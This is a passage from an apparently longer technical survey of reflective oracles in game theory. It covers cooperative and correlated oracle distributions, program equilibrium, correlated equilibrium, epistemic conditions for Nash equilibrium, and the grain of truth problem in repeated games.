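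The procedure also works when players disagree about what is fair. Suppose each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it a payoff of 0.7 and the other 0.6. If its own payoff falls below 0.7, it requires the other's to fall below 0.6 by at least a tenth as much, so that the other cannot gain from the disagreement. If it cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, it therefore requires p to be at most (40q + 23) / 70.

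When both players insist on this, the best outcome they both accept is for each to cooperate with probability 23/30, or about 0.77. Each gets about 0.59, which is less than the 0.67 from full cooperation but much more than the 0.33 from mutual defection.

According to a comment under the post, the project began as a search for an agent that cooperates with its copy under every reflective oracle and is never exploited, even slightly. An agent that considers only its opponent's probability of cooperating cannot do both. To avoid exploitation, it must always defect against an opponent that always defects. But mutual defection is then a consistent outcome when the agent meets its copy, and some reflective oracle will produce it. The remaining options are to allow a little exploitation, consider more than the opponent's probability of cooperating, or rely on a well-chosen oracle.

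### Agents that look for joint improvements

Stuart Armstrong tried changing the agents instead of the oracle. The simplest agents in his post on superrationality, described earlier, shift their strategies slightly whenever a small change would benefit both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain if each cooperates a little more, which is possible unless at least one of them already always cooperates. Play can therefore settle only where at least one player always cooperates, up to a small error.

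This leads the agent to always cooperate against an opponent that always defects, so the agent gets nothing and the opponent gets 1. The outcome is still Pareto optimal, because any change that helped the agent would hurt the opponent.

Armstrong's next agent defects if its payoff is clearly below the 1/3 that it can guarantee itself. It therefore defects almost all the time against the unconditional defector. When it plays its copy, one of them always cooperates and the other cooperates at least half the time, apart from small errors. Their payoffs can range from 2/3 each to 5/6 for one and 1/3 for the other, so the split can still be very unequal.

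Demanding more than 1/3 can make mutual defection possible again. Suppose each player defects whenever it expects less than 0.5. If the oracle reports that both will defect, both expect only 1/3, so both defect, which makes the report true. If each demands 0.7, no outcome satisfies both, so they cannot settle on cooperation. Armstrong designed more elaborate standards that avoid the self-fulfilling report of defection, but found that doing better against some opponents generally means doing worse against others.

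In Stag Hunt, the simplest agents can get stuck hunting hare, but a cooperative oracle would select the outcome in which both hunt stag.

### Refusing unfair offers

In the Ultimatum Game, a responder's rule for refusing offers affects which offers it gets. Suppose the players are dividing $100 and the responder refuses anything below $90. A proposer who knows this does best to offer $90, which rewards the responder for being extortionate. But if the proposer's program always keeps $90, it offers only $10, the responder refuses, and both get nothing.

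The 2018 write-up describes a more moderate rule, based on an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Suppose the responder considers an even split fair. If the proposer offers x dollars, with x below 50, the responder refuses with probability

y(50 − x) / (100 − x)

where y is a number between 1 and 2. The proposer keeps 100 − x dollars if the responder accepts, so its expected payoff is 100 − x − y(50 − x). When y is 1, this is always $50, so a less generous offer gains nothing. When y is above 1, the proposer does best to offer $50.

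If the proposer sincerely thinks a 60/40 split in its own favour is fair, it offers $40. If y is 1, the responder refuses with probability 1/6, so the proposer gets $50 on average and the responder $33.33. A responder who always refused offers below $50 would leave both with nothing. If y is 1.2, the responder refuses with probability 1/5, and the averages fall to $48 and $32.

The responder here is not a best responder, since refusing $40 costs it $40. Its rule works because the proposer can predict the refusal and take it into account. The rule also requires a standard of fairness, and Garrabrant leaves open how a player should choose one.

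The rule for one game also doesn't carry over directly to others. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Swerving is worth 2 whatever the other driver does. Going straight is worth 3 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves two thirds of the time and gets 2 on average.

The write-up suggests a player that goes straight as often as its opponent does, but always goes straight if the opponent swerves more than 5/6 of the time. With a cooperative oracle, two copies of this player each swerve 5/6 of the time and get 25/12, or about 2.08. Against a best responder, this player goes straight and gets 3, while the other swerves and gets 2. The 5/6 exception was designed for Chicken, and the write-up lists finding a single rule for all games as an unsolved problem.

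### Letting the players narrow the choice

*Distributed Cooperation* considers whether the players could find a Pareto optimal outcome themselves, without anyone selecting the oracle for them. It divides the possible combinations of mixed strategies into small cells. Each player ranks the cells by its own payoff at their centres, and ranks any Pareto improvement on a cell above that cell.

Each round randomly assigns the players different cells from those already eliminated. Each player changes its strategy to rule out every outcome in its assigned cells, and may also eliminate more cells from the bottom of its own ranking. The post proves that some assignment always allows at least one more elimination, so eventually only one cell remains. No other cell can be a Pareto improvement on the remaining one, because every player would have ranked the remaining cell lower and eliminated it first.

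A commenter found a flaw in the use of cell centres. Suppose the final cell gives three players payoffs of 2, 2 and 3, and another cell's centre gives 100, 100 and 2.9999999. Moving to that centre is not a Pareto improvement, because the third player loses a tiny amount. But a point very close to it might give 100, 100 and 3, which would make two players much better off without hurting the third. Using smaller cells does not guarantee a better result. The post's author proposed accepting an outcome if no other outcome would make every player better off by more than a small amount.

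### Choosing programs instead of actions

Program equilibrium is another way to reach cooperation, in which players choose programs that can read each other's source code before acting. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither gains by submitting something else, because the opponent's program would then defect. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that equilibria between programs can produce any payoffs that independent mixed strategies can, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. But the identical-code test is fragile, because an extra space in one program makes both defect.

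A more robust program cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs eventually stop simulating each other, because each new simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the program does so with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. When it plays a copy of itself, this probability must equal q, so q = 1 and both programs always cooperate. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan remarks that copying the opponent without the ε could work with a reflective oracle, "depending on the reflective oracle". Adding ε removes that dependence, but the program then cooperates with probability ε even against an opponent that always defects.

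*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players who choose numbers instead of writing programs. A player's probability of cooperating rises with its own number plus γ times its opponent's, where γ measures how strongly it responds to the opponent. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number to raise its own payoff. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, players who start near even odds move towards cooperation if γ is above 1/2 and towards defection if it is below. The threshold is 1/2 because cooperating slightly more lowers a player's payoff by half as much as an equal increase in its opponent's cooperation raises it. A player therefore gains by raising its number if its opponent's probability of cooperating rises by more than half as much as its own.

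## Oracles whose answers are correlated

Fallenstein and colleagues assume that every call to the oracle is independent. If the oracle can instead correlate its answers to different players, the players no longer have to play a Nash equilibrium, and how they play depends on exactly what they ask the oracle.

To link the answers, we replace the oracle with an oracle distribution. A deterministic oracle is a list with one definite answer for each query, and an oracle distribution gives each such list a probability. We draw one list at random before play begins, and everyone's answers come from it. For example, suppose two lists are equally likely. One sends the first of two radio stations to frequency 0 and the second to frequency 1, and the other does the reverse. Each station's frequency is random, but the stations never interfere, whereas with independent answers they sometimes would.

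A program that repeats a query now gets the same answer every time, because the list doesn't change during play.

### Keeping the original question

The group that met at Stanford in May 2015 first considered changing only the oracle. The reflection conditions stay the same, except that a machine's probability of returning 1 is also taken over the random draw of the list. Each player still makes the same query about its comparison machine.

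The group called the result a joint Nash equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which every action a player sometimes takes is a best response to the overall distribution of the others' actions. The player ignores any correlation between its own action and theirs, because its comparison machine replaces the player's output and the probability that this machine returns 1 is an average over all the lists. That average includes lists that would have given the player a different answer. Correlations among the other players' actions still count, because the machine runs all their programs with the same list.

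In a two-player game, each player has only one opponent, so only how often that opponent takes each action matters. A distribution is therefore a joint Nash equilibrium exactly when the players' separate action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, however the oracle links their actions. In Matching Pennies, for example, the oracle may make the players' choices match in every game, so that the second player always loses.

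With three players, the players' separate probabilities need not form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a third player can bet that the two players in Matching Pennies will make the same choice. The bet pays 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and declining it pays 0.6. The third player should bet if the oracle always makes them match, but should decline if they choose independently with the same odds, because the bet would then win only half the time.

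### Correlated equilibrium

The player who always loses at Matching Pennies could win every game by doing the opposite of what the oracle answers. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, rules out such cases. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes a chance device that picks a combination of actions and suggests to each player its own part, without revealing the rest. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the suggestions while the others follow them. For every action a that the device might suggest to player i, and every alternative a′, this requires

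Σ P(b | a) × u_i(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a) × u_i(a′, b)

The sums run over every possible combination b of the other players' actions, and P(b | a) is the probability that the others receive b given that player i receives a.

One of Aumann's examples is Chicken, with different payoffs from the version described earlier.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
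| **Player 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one player yields and the other dares. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and gets 14/3, or about 4.67, on average.

Suppose a device gives equal probability to the three outcomes other than 0, 0. A player who receives "dare" knows that the other has received "yield", and gets 7 by daring instead of 6 by yielding. A player who receives "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding is worth (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 and daring is worth (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5. Both players do best by following the suggestions, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each gets (6 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 5 on average, and no mixture of the Nash equilibria gives both players that much.

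They can do slightly better if the device has a 1/2 chance of suggesting that both yield and a 1/4 chance of suggesting each of the two outcomes in which only one yields. Each then gets 5.25 on average, which Spohn gives as the highest equal payoff in a correlated equilibrium of this game.

The table compares these distributions with one in which the players always make the same choice.

| Both yield | Only player 1 yields | Only player 2 yields | Neither yields | Average payoff | Joint Nash? | Correlated? |
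|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 14/3 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 21/4 | No | Yes |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 4 | Yes | No |

The distribution worth 5 is also a joint Nash equilibrium, because each player yields two thirds of the time, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The distribution worth 21/4 is not, because each player yields three quarters of the time, and daring is the better response to an opponent who yields that often. If the players always make the same choice, a player who is told to dare knows the other will dare too, and should yield instead.

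### Taylor's construction

Taylor later found a type of oracle query that leads to correlated equilibria. Each machine writes a query that lists possible answers and gives each a score. The score can depend on the oracle's answers to other machines, and the best answer is the one with the highest expected score. For a player in a game, the possible answers are its actions, and an action's score is the player's payoff from taking it while the others follow the oracle's answers. As before, Kleene's theorem lets the machines refer to one another.

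An oracle distribution is reflective if, for every machine M and every answer a that M receives with positive probability, a has the highest expected score under the distribution conditional on M receiving a. The original question used the overall distribution instead.

Taylor considers only finite sets of machines that provably halt, and requires that a query not depend on its own answer. Otherwise a machine could give a score of 1 to the answer it doesn't receive and 0 to the one it does. This is a version of the liar machine, but a fair coin flip doesn't solve it, because conditioning on an answer removes its randomness, and the other answer then scores higher.

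For the players' machines, Taylor's condition is the same inequality that defines a correlated equilibrium, so their reflective oracle distributions correspond exactly to the game's correlated equilibria. In Chicken, one such distribution assigns probability 1/3 to each of three lists, and at least one player yields under each list.

### Existence and convexity

Taylor proves that reflective oracle distributions exist by considering distributions that choose the answer to each machine independently. Each such distribution determines which answers are best for every query. By Kakutani's theorem, some distribution uses only answers that are best under that same distribution. Taylor's condition requires each answer to be best given that the oracle returned it, but that makes no difference here, because the other answers are independent of it and the query doesn't depend on its own answer. Applied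 to a game, this argument gives a Nash equilibrium, which is also a correlated equilibrium.

For games, proving that correlated equilibria exist doesn't require a fixed-point theorem. *Topics in Games, Learning, and Optimization*, lecture notes from SUTD, a university in Singapore, points to a 1989 proof by Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler that doesn't use one.

Taylor also proves that reflective oracle distributions, unlike ordinary reflective oracles, form a convex set. Suppose a mixture of two reflective distributions sometimes gives M the answer a.

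- If only one of the two distributions ever gives this answer, then M's receiving a means that the list came from that distribution, under which a is a best answer.
- If both sometimes give it, the blend conditional on a is a weighted average of the two distributions conditional on a. Since a has the highest expected score under each, it also has the highest under their average.

In Stag Hunt, for example, a distribution can have both hunters hunt stag half the time and hare the other half. A hunter who receives "stag" knows that the other has received it too, so both follow their answers. The earlier blend of two ordinary oracles failed because it randomized each hunter's answer independently.

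Sharing a list is not enough to make the set convex. With the original question, each hunter considers only that the other hunts stag half the time, which is not often enough to make hunting stag worthwhile. This blend of two joint Nash equilibria is therefore not a joint Nash equilibrium itself.

### What convexity makes possible

As the value of a hare, h, rises from −1 to 5, an ordinary reflective oracle has to change its answers abruptly at some point, but a reflective oracle distribution can change gradually. When h is between 0 and 4, the distribution can make both hunters hunt stag with probability 1 − h/4 and both hunt hare with probability h/4. The probability of hunting stag falls from 1 at h = 0 to 0 at h = 4, which matches the answers required outside that range.

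Taylor's follow-up post, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, proves a more general result about how the set of reflective distributions varies with the parameters of the queries, such as a game's payoffs. The set is never empty and always convex. If a sequence of parameters converges, and the reflective distributions chosen for them converge too, the limit is reflective for the limiting parameters. This is because any answer with positive probability in the limit also has positive probability at every point late enough in the sequence. At those points, that answer is at least as good as every alternative, and this remains true in the limit.

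A map with these properties is a Kakutani map, which the post describes as a lot like a continuous function. The parameters can also describe the players' policies, so players might be able to reason about how changing a policy would change the equilibrium they play. The post raises this possibility but doesn't construct such players.

Convexity does not make equilibrium selection easier. When h is between 0 and 4, Stag Hunt has infinitely many correlated equilibria, and whoever specifies the distribution still has to choose one.

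### Computing a correlated equilibrium

In Chicken, let x be the probability that both players yield, y that only player 1 yields, z that only player 2 yields, and w that neither yields. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium exactly when y and z are each at least x/2 and at least 2w. These conditions are linear, so linear programming can find a solution quickly. The conditions for a mixed Nash equilibrium are generally harder to solve because the players choose independently, so the conditions involve products of their probabilities.

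Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, describe the usual contrast between correlated and Nash equilibria. When a normal-form game's description lists every payoff, finding a correlated equilibrium takes time polynomial in the length of the description, but finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players.

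Taylor conjectures that approximate reflective oracle distributions for a finite set of queries can also be found in polynomial time, perhaps by turning the problem into one about correlated equilibria. A natural way to do this is to treat each machine as a player, its possible answers as actions and their scores as payoffs. But a full table of payoffs grows exponentially with the number of machines. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2008 algorithm by Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden that avoids the table. It works if each player has few enough actions and expected payoffs can be calculated quickly when players randomize independently. Taylor's definition doesn't guarantee that expected scores can be calculated this quickly.

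The same paper shows that the advantage over Nash equilibria disappears in some larger games. In a polytope game, each player chooses a point from a region with flat sides. The region can have exponentially many corners, each of which is a pure strategy. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, at least if the error must be small and the solution may list only a limited number of combinations.

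The proof replaces fixed points with fixed sets. A fixed set of a function f is a finite set in which every point is a weighted average of the values that f takes on the set. If f(x) = 1 − x, the only fixed point is 1/2, but 0 and 1 form a fixed set because f swaps them. In general, small and accurate fixed sets are as hard to find as fixed points. Anagnostides and colleagues list as an open question how hard it is to compute correlated equilibria in games where players move several times.

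### The two assumptions behind Nash equilibrium

In Taylor's construction, a player treats the oracle's answer as evidence about what the others will do, then holds their behaviour fixed while it compares its actions. Harper's test for ratifiable choices makes the same comparison, which is still a form of causal reasoning. Aumann explains that the player conditions "on the substantive information that leads him to make this choice" rather than on the choice itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by defecting whatever it learns about the other, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

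An evidential reasoner would evaluate the alternative a′ using P(b | a′) instead of P(b | a). Spohn defines dependency equilibria this way, and in Chicken they allow both players to always yield and get 6 each. Taylor later designed conditional oracles for evidential agents, and these oracles allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the oracle's answers are independent, a player learns nothing about the others' answers from its own. P(b | a) is then the same for every a, and both joint Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium reduce to Nash equilibrium. Theorem 4.1 therefore depends on the oracle giving independent answers and on each player making a causal best response to them. If the answers are correlated, causal reasoners can play other equilibria. Players who don't reason causally can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they always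 make definite choices.

The independence in the 2015 theorem is an assumption about the oracle. It doesn't follow from the rules of a normal-form game, in which no player's action affects another's. Spohn, writing with Mantas Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus, calls it a fallacy to infer independence in this way, because two events can be correlated through a common cause even if neither affects the other. In an oracle distribution, the common cause is the list that chance draws before play begins.

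## What the players must share and know

Independent answers and causal reasoning are not the only assumptions behind Theorem 4.1. It also makes three assumptions about the players:

- each agent's comparison machine contains the true world program, F, and the actual code of every other agent;
- all the agents consult the same oracle, which is reflective on all of their comparison queries;
- each agent maximises expected utility, by taking the action that the oracle's answer indicates.

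Players can make some mistakes about the world and still play an equilibrium, though not necessarily one of the real game. Suppose player 1 in standard Matching Pennies wrongly believes that matching on tails pays half as much as matching on heads, and player 2 has player 1's code, including the mistake. The proof still works if we calculate each player's payoffs from that player's own world program. The two therefore play the equilibrium of the game with these payoffs, in which player 2 chooses heads a third of the time. This isn't an equilibrium of the real game, because player 1 could win two thirds of the time by always playing tails.

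### A false model of the opponent

An error about the other player can do more harm. Suppose player 1's comparison machine contains the machine from an earlier example, which plays heads with probability 0.6, instead of player 2's code. Player 1 then always plays heads, as before. Player 2's comparison machine contains player 1's real code, so player 2 always plays tails and wins every time. The oracle has answered both queries truthfully, but player 1's query was about the wrong opponent.

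Even a model of the opponent that gives the equilibrium odds is not enough. If player 1 models its opponent as a fair coin, its two actions have the same expected payoff, and the oracle may answer 1 every time. Player 1 then always plays heads, player 2 switches to tails, and player 1 again always loses. This could not happen if the comparison machine contained the opponent's actual code, because player 2's switch would change the correct answer to player 1's query.

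### Players with different oracles

Suppose both players have the right code, but player 1 consults an oracle O and player 2 consults a different oracle, O′. Each oracle is reflective about machines that use it. When player 1 asks O about a machine that contains player 2's program, the answer describes how that program would behave if it consulted O, but the real player 2 consults O′.

In standard Matching Pennies, the players still reach equilibrium if they consult different reflective oracles. The game has only one equilibrium, so under every reflective oracle both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each player's prediction of the other is right by coincidence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect whichever reflective oracles they use.

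In Stag Hunt, however, one reflective oracle O might lead both hunters to hunt stag, while another, O′, leads both to hunt hare. If the first hunter consults O and the second consults O′, the first hunts stag alone and gets nothing.

The players can also fail to reach an equilibrium in Matching Pennies if only one oracle can answer queries about machines that use the other. Suppose player 1 uses O, player 2 uses O′, and only O′ can answer queries about the other player's actual machine. Player 1 plays heads half the time, which leaves player 2 indifferent, so O′ may make player 2 play heads every time. Player 1 still expects even odds because it relies on O, and it wins half the time when it could always win. A shared oracle would prevent this because player 1's query would then depend on what player 2 really does.

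If each oracle gives true answers about machines that use either one, the players are again in equilibrium, because their two queries must meet the same conditions as before. Wyeth and colleagues consider giving each player a separate oracle in games where the players have different sets of actions. They point out that these oracles would have to answer questions about each other consistently, and instead use a single oracle that distinguishes the players' action sets. The players can use separate physical devices, since separate calls are independent anyway, as long as each player's answers are true of the other player.

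If a program always halts and never consults an oracle, its output probability is the same under any two reflective oracles, and their answers about it can differ only when the threshold in the query exactly equals that probability. Players with different oracles could therefore agree about such programs and still make incompatible predictions about each other.

### What common knowledge of rationality implies

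Epistemic game theory studies how players' beliefs and rationality affect their choices. One of its main questions is what players have to know for a Nash equilibrium to follow. A natural guess is that their rationality need only be common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently showed that this is not enough. They asked what players can conclude from rationality and the information they have, and both arrived at rationalizability, a weaker concept than equilibrium. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, where that belief gives positive probability only to strategies the others could justify in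 the same way.

In Matching Pennies, player 1 can justify heads by expecting player 2 to play heads. Player 2 would play heads if it expected tails from player 1. Player 1 would play tails if it expected tails from player 2, who would play tails if it expected heads from player 1. This returns the chain to its start, so it can repeat forever without either player expecting an irrational choice. Both actions are therefore rationalizable for both players, so common knowledge of rationality rules nothing out.

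Bernheim's example has a single equilibrium in pure strategies. The table omits each player's fourth strategy, which is not rationalizable. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's.

| | B plays b1 | B plays b2 | B plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a1** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **A plays a2** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **A plays a3** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The equilibrium is a2 and b2. But A can justify a1 by expecting B to play b3. B would play b3 if it expected a3, A would play a3 if it expected b1, and B would play b1 if it expected a1. So a1, a3, b1 and b3 are all rationalizable. Bernheim adds that if the players used only these four strategies and were equally good at outguessing each other, each would average 3.5, compared with 3 at the equilibrium.

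Rationalizability narrows some games to a single outcome, but not others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is not a best response to any belief about an opponent whose choice is independent, so only defection is rationalizable. In Stag Hunt, both actions are rationalizable, so any of the four outcomes can occur.

Rationalizability thus assumes that the players have common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality "and nothing more", in the words of *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*. Bernheim concludes that Nash equilibrium comes from extra restrictions on players' expectations, which may or may not be plausible in a particular game. A shared reflective oracle imposes such a restriction. In Bernheim's game it rules out the chain that justifies a1, because A's query is about B's actual program, and no reflective oracle makes that program play b3.

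### The conditions for Nash equilibrium

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for sufficient conditions for equilibrium that assume as little as possible. They count a player as knowing something if the player gives it probability 1.

If every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what strategies the others have chosen, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the rest. The players don't have to know that the others are rational, or what the others' payoffs are. This also holds for players who deliberately randomise, as long as they know the probabilities the others use. They don't have to know how the randomisation will turn out.

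The players need to know little about each other's reasoning, as one of the paper's examples shows. In the game HiLo, each player gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose that both choose low and each is certain that the other will. This is an equilibrium, even if the first player thinks there is an even chance that the second is irrational and is choosing low while unsure what the first will do. Choosing low would be irrational if, for example, the second player thought the first equally likely to choose high or low, because low would then be worth only 1/2 to it and high would be worth 1.

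In the paper's two main theorems, mixed strategies are the players' beliefs about each other's actions. With two players, these beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other believes. With three or more, the players also need a common prior, and these beliefs must be common knowledge. A common prior means that the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs.

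All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since Aumann and Brandenburger point out that players can also blunder into an equilibrium by accident.

Theorem 4.1 is closest to the opening observation, in its version for players who randomise:

| What the observation requires | What provides it in Theorem 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Each player is rational | The agent's program, which acts on the answer to its comparison query |
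| Each player knows its own payoffs | The utility function and the true world program inside the comparison machine |
| Each player knows the others' mixed strategies | The others' actual code inside the comparison machine, and the shared oracle |

An agent makes one query and acts as a player who knew its opponent's odds of choosing each action would, though it never learns those odds. The theorem also doesn't require any agent to believe that the others are rational. If one of them were a machine that always played heads, the rest would still play best responses to it.

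The shared oracle therefore supplies only the last condition, but it also ensures that the agents agree about each other's odds. The theorem for three or more players needs a common prior and common knowledge to guarantee this agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the players' beliefs form a correlated equilibrium if we drop the theorem's independence assumption, and need only be rationalizable if we drop the common prior. An oracle with correlated answers can also produce a correlated equilibrium.

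The encyclopedia also reports a long-standing complaint that such results don't explain how players come to have correct beliefs about each other's choices. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* concludes that this justification of Nash equilibrium is unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior. The oracle makes the required beliefs possible for players who choose simultaneously, but one could fairly ask how they all came to have the same oracle.

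### Could real players share an oracle?

Wyeth and colleagues, whose results cover much more general games, ask whether reflective oracles could be a reasonable model of how people think about one another. People should assume that others have roughly as much computing power as they do, and because that power is limited, any chain of reasoning about what someone else thinks has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one way to model where it stops. But the results depend on all the players using the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify.

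They think it is more plausible in three settings. The first is an agent that predicts its own behaviour as well as its surroundings. It can sensibly use one oracle for both, and its surroundings don't have to use an oracle at all. This is the strongest case but the least relevant to games, because the agent doesn't have to agree with anyone else.

More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might in effect share an oracle. The parts of a mind could share a mechanism for making predictions because they developed together or because a designer built them that way. A culture can give people similar expectations, but outsiders may not share them. Bernheim illustrates the problem with Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without arranging a place. Natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the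 Empire State Building, so two natives or two tourists usually find each other. But if a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows where the other would normally go, neither place is the obvious choice.

Culture also provides much less than the theorem assumes. Two hunters can learn from it that people around them hunt stag, but the theorem requires predictions about the particular programs the players are running, and those predictions have to be exactly right when two actions are tied.

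### The case for the idealisation

Fallenstein and colleagues aim to show that the perfect reasoners of decision theory can exist in a world that contains others like them. They don't present these agents as realistic. For this aim, they need only one consistent world in which opponents are an ordinary part of the environment, so it doesn't matter whether any actual players share an oracle.

They also suggest that the model could help to separate the effects of two differences between real agents and the ideal ones of decision theory. Real agents have limited computing power, and they are part of the world they reason about. In the model, agents are part of the world but can reason without limit.

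Within the model, it is fairly natural to assume that agents share an oracle. The laws of physics depend on the oracle, so everything in the world is subject to the same one, just as two real players are subject to the same gravity. An agent with a different oracle would be wrong about physics. This argument applies only within the model and gives no reason to expect people or actual computer programs to agree in the same way.

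### What kind of foundation?

The subtitle of the 2015 paper calls reflective oracles "A Foundation for Classical Game Theory". The description is accurate if it refers to a proof of consistency. The paper proves that perfectly rational machines can predict each other while playing if they have a reflective oracle and their predictions may be probabilities. Binmore had thought that perfectly rational machines could not do this. Objections to the shared oracle don't affect the proof, because one example is enough to show consistency.

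The result doesn't fully explain why equilibrium occurs, because it assumes that the players' predictions are correct. Bernheim's warning about equilibrium applies here too. A Nash equilibrium is the only kind of outcome that players can all correctly anticipate and still bring about, but they won't necessarily anticipate it. In a game played once, no process brings their expectations into agreement.

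The result gives a player a reason to choose an equilibrium strategy only if the player has good grounds to trust the oracle's predictions. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to do so when strategies are private. If an opponent has usually chosen rock in similar games of Rock, Paper, Scissors, it is sensible to play paper, whatever the equilibrium odds are. An oracle agent whose model contained that opponent would also play paper.

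That player relies on experience, an obvious place to look for correct predictions without an oracle. Bernheim doubted that repeating a game could provide them. If the players don't realise that they are repeating a game, he argued, nothing connects one round to the next. If they do realise it, the whole series is a new, larger game, and they must choose their strategies for that game without knowing each other's.

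## Repeated games in which players must learn about each other

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, accept Bernheim's point that a repeated game is one larger game. In their model, each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies in that larger game and updates them during play. If those beliefs meet one condition, the players come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium.

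### The grain of truth

The same players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions and maximises its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A strategy now gives the probabilities of a player's next action after every possible history of play. Each player has a prior, a probability distribution over the others' strategies, and plays a best response to its beliefs.

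A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the other players actually use. When every player's prior meets this condition, the players' predictions become accurate. For any ε above zero, play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy. The players do not have to know each other's payoffs.

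A small prior probability is enough because a Bayesian can make only a limited number of bad predictions about a strategy it considers possible. Suppose the opponent always plays heads, and the player's prior gives this strategy a probability of 1%. The player must then give a run of heads of any length a probability of at least 1%. That probability is the product of the probabilities the player gives heads in each round. Since 0.9^44 is less than 0.01, the player can give heads a probability of 90% or less in at most 43 rounds.

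The player learns to predict only what actually happens, so it may stay wrong forever about how the opponent would respond to a move that nobody makes.

### Why such priors are hard to find

All the players have to meet the condition at once. Each player's strategy is a best response to its own prior, and the others must have considered that strategy possible. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives an example in which this fails. In Matching Pennies, each player is certain that the other tosses the same biased coin in every round, but is unsure of the bias. The best response is to choose heads or tails without randomizing, based on the current estimate of the bias. So neither player tosses a coin, although each was certain that the other would.

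Enlarging the set of strategies the players consider does not usually help, because the best strategy against a player who considers a given set is usually outside that set. Adding it creates a new best strategy that is also outside the set (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016).

The set of strategies that players consider can be too small or too large to model learning. If each player considers only the strategies of one particular equilibrium, the condition holds, but the players have nothing to learn. If they consider every possible strategy, there are too many for a prior to give each one a positive probability.

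Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example that does work, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A grim-trigger strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One strategy in the class has no fixed round and never defects first. Suppose a player is certain that its opponent will first defect in round 10. With the payoffs used earlier, and if each round counts more than half as much as the one before, the player should cooperate through round 8 and defect from round 9 on. It then gets 1 instead of 2/3 in round 9, and its plan is itself a grim-trigger strategy.

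The same is true for any prior over the class. If both players hold such priors, they either cooperate forever or both eventually start to defect and never stop.

Leike and colleagues point out that the example no longer works if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Suppose both players have just defected, and one is almost certain that the other is playing tit-for-tat. If that player is patient enough, it should cooperate, giving up 1/3 in this round to get 2/3 instead of 1/3 in every later one. Neither a grim-trigger strategy nor tit-for-tat would cooperate at that point, so the best response lies outside the enlarged class.

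Finding a large class that contains a grain of truth became known as the grain of truth problem. The first non-trivial example came from the work on reflective oracles, 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper by Wyeth and colleagues' count.

### The strategies an oracle machine can play

To define the class, we fix a reflective oracle and include every strategy that a probabilistic oracle machine can carry out with it. This covers all the strategies that ordinary programs can play, including tit-for-tat and every computable grim trigger. The class solves the problem because it has two properties:

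- It contains a mixture, ζ, that dominates the whole class. For every strategy π in the class there is a constant c above zero such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it.
- It contains a best response to any opponents whose strategies are in the class, in any game that an ordinary program can simulate.

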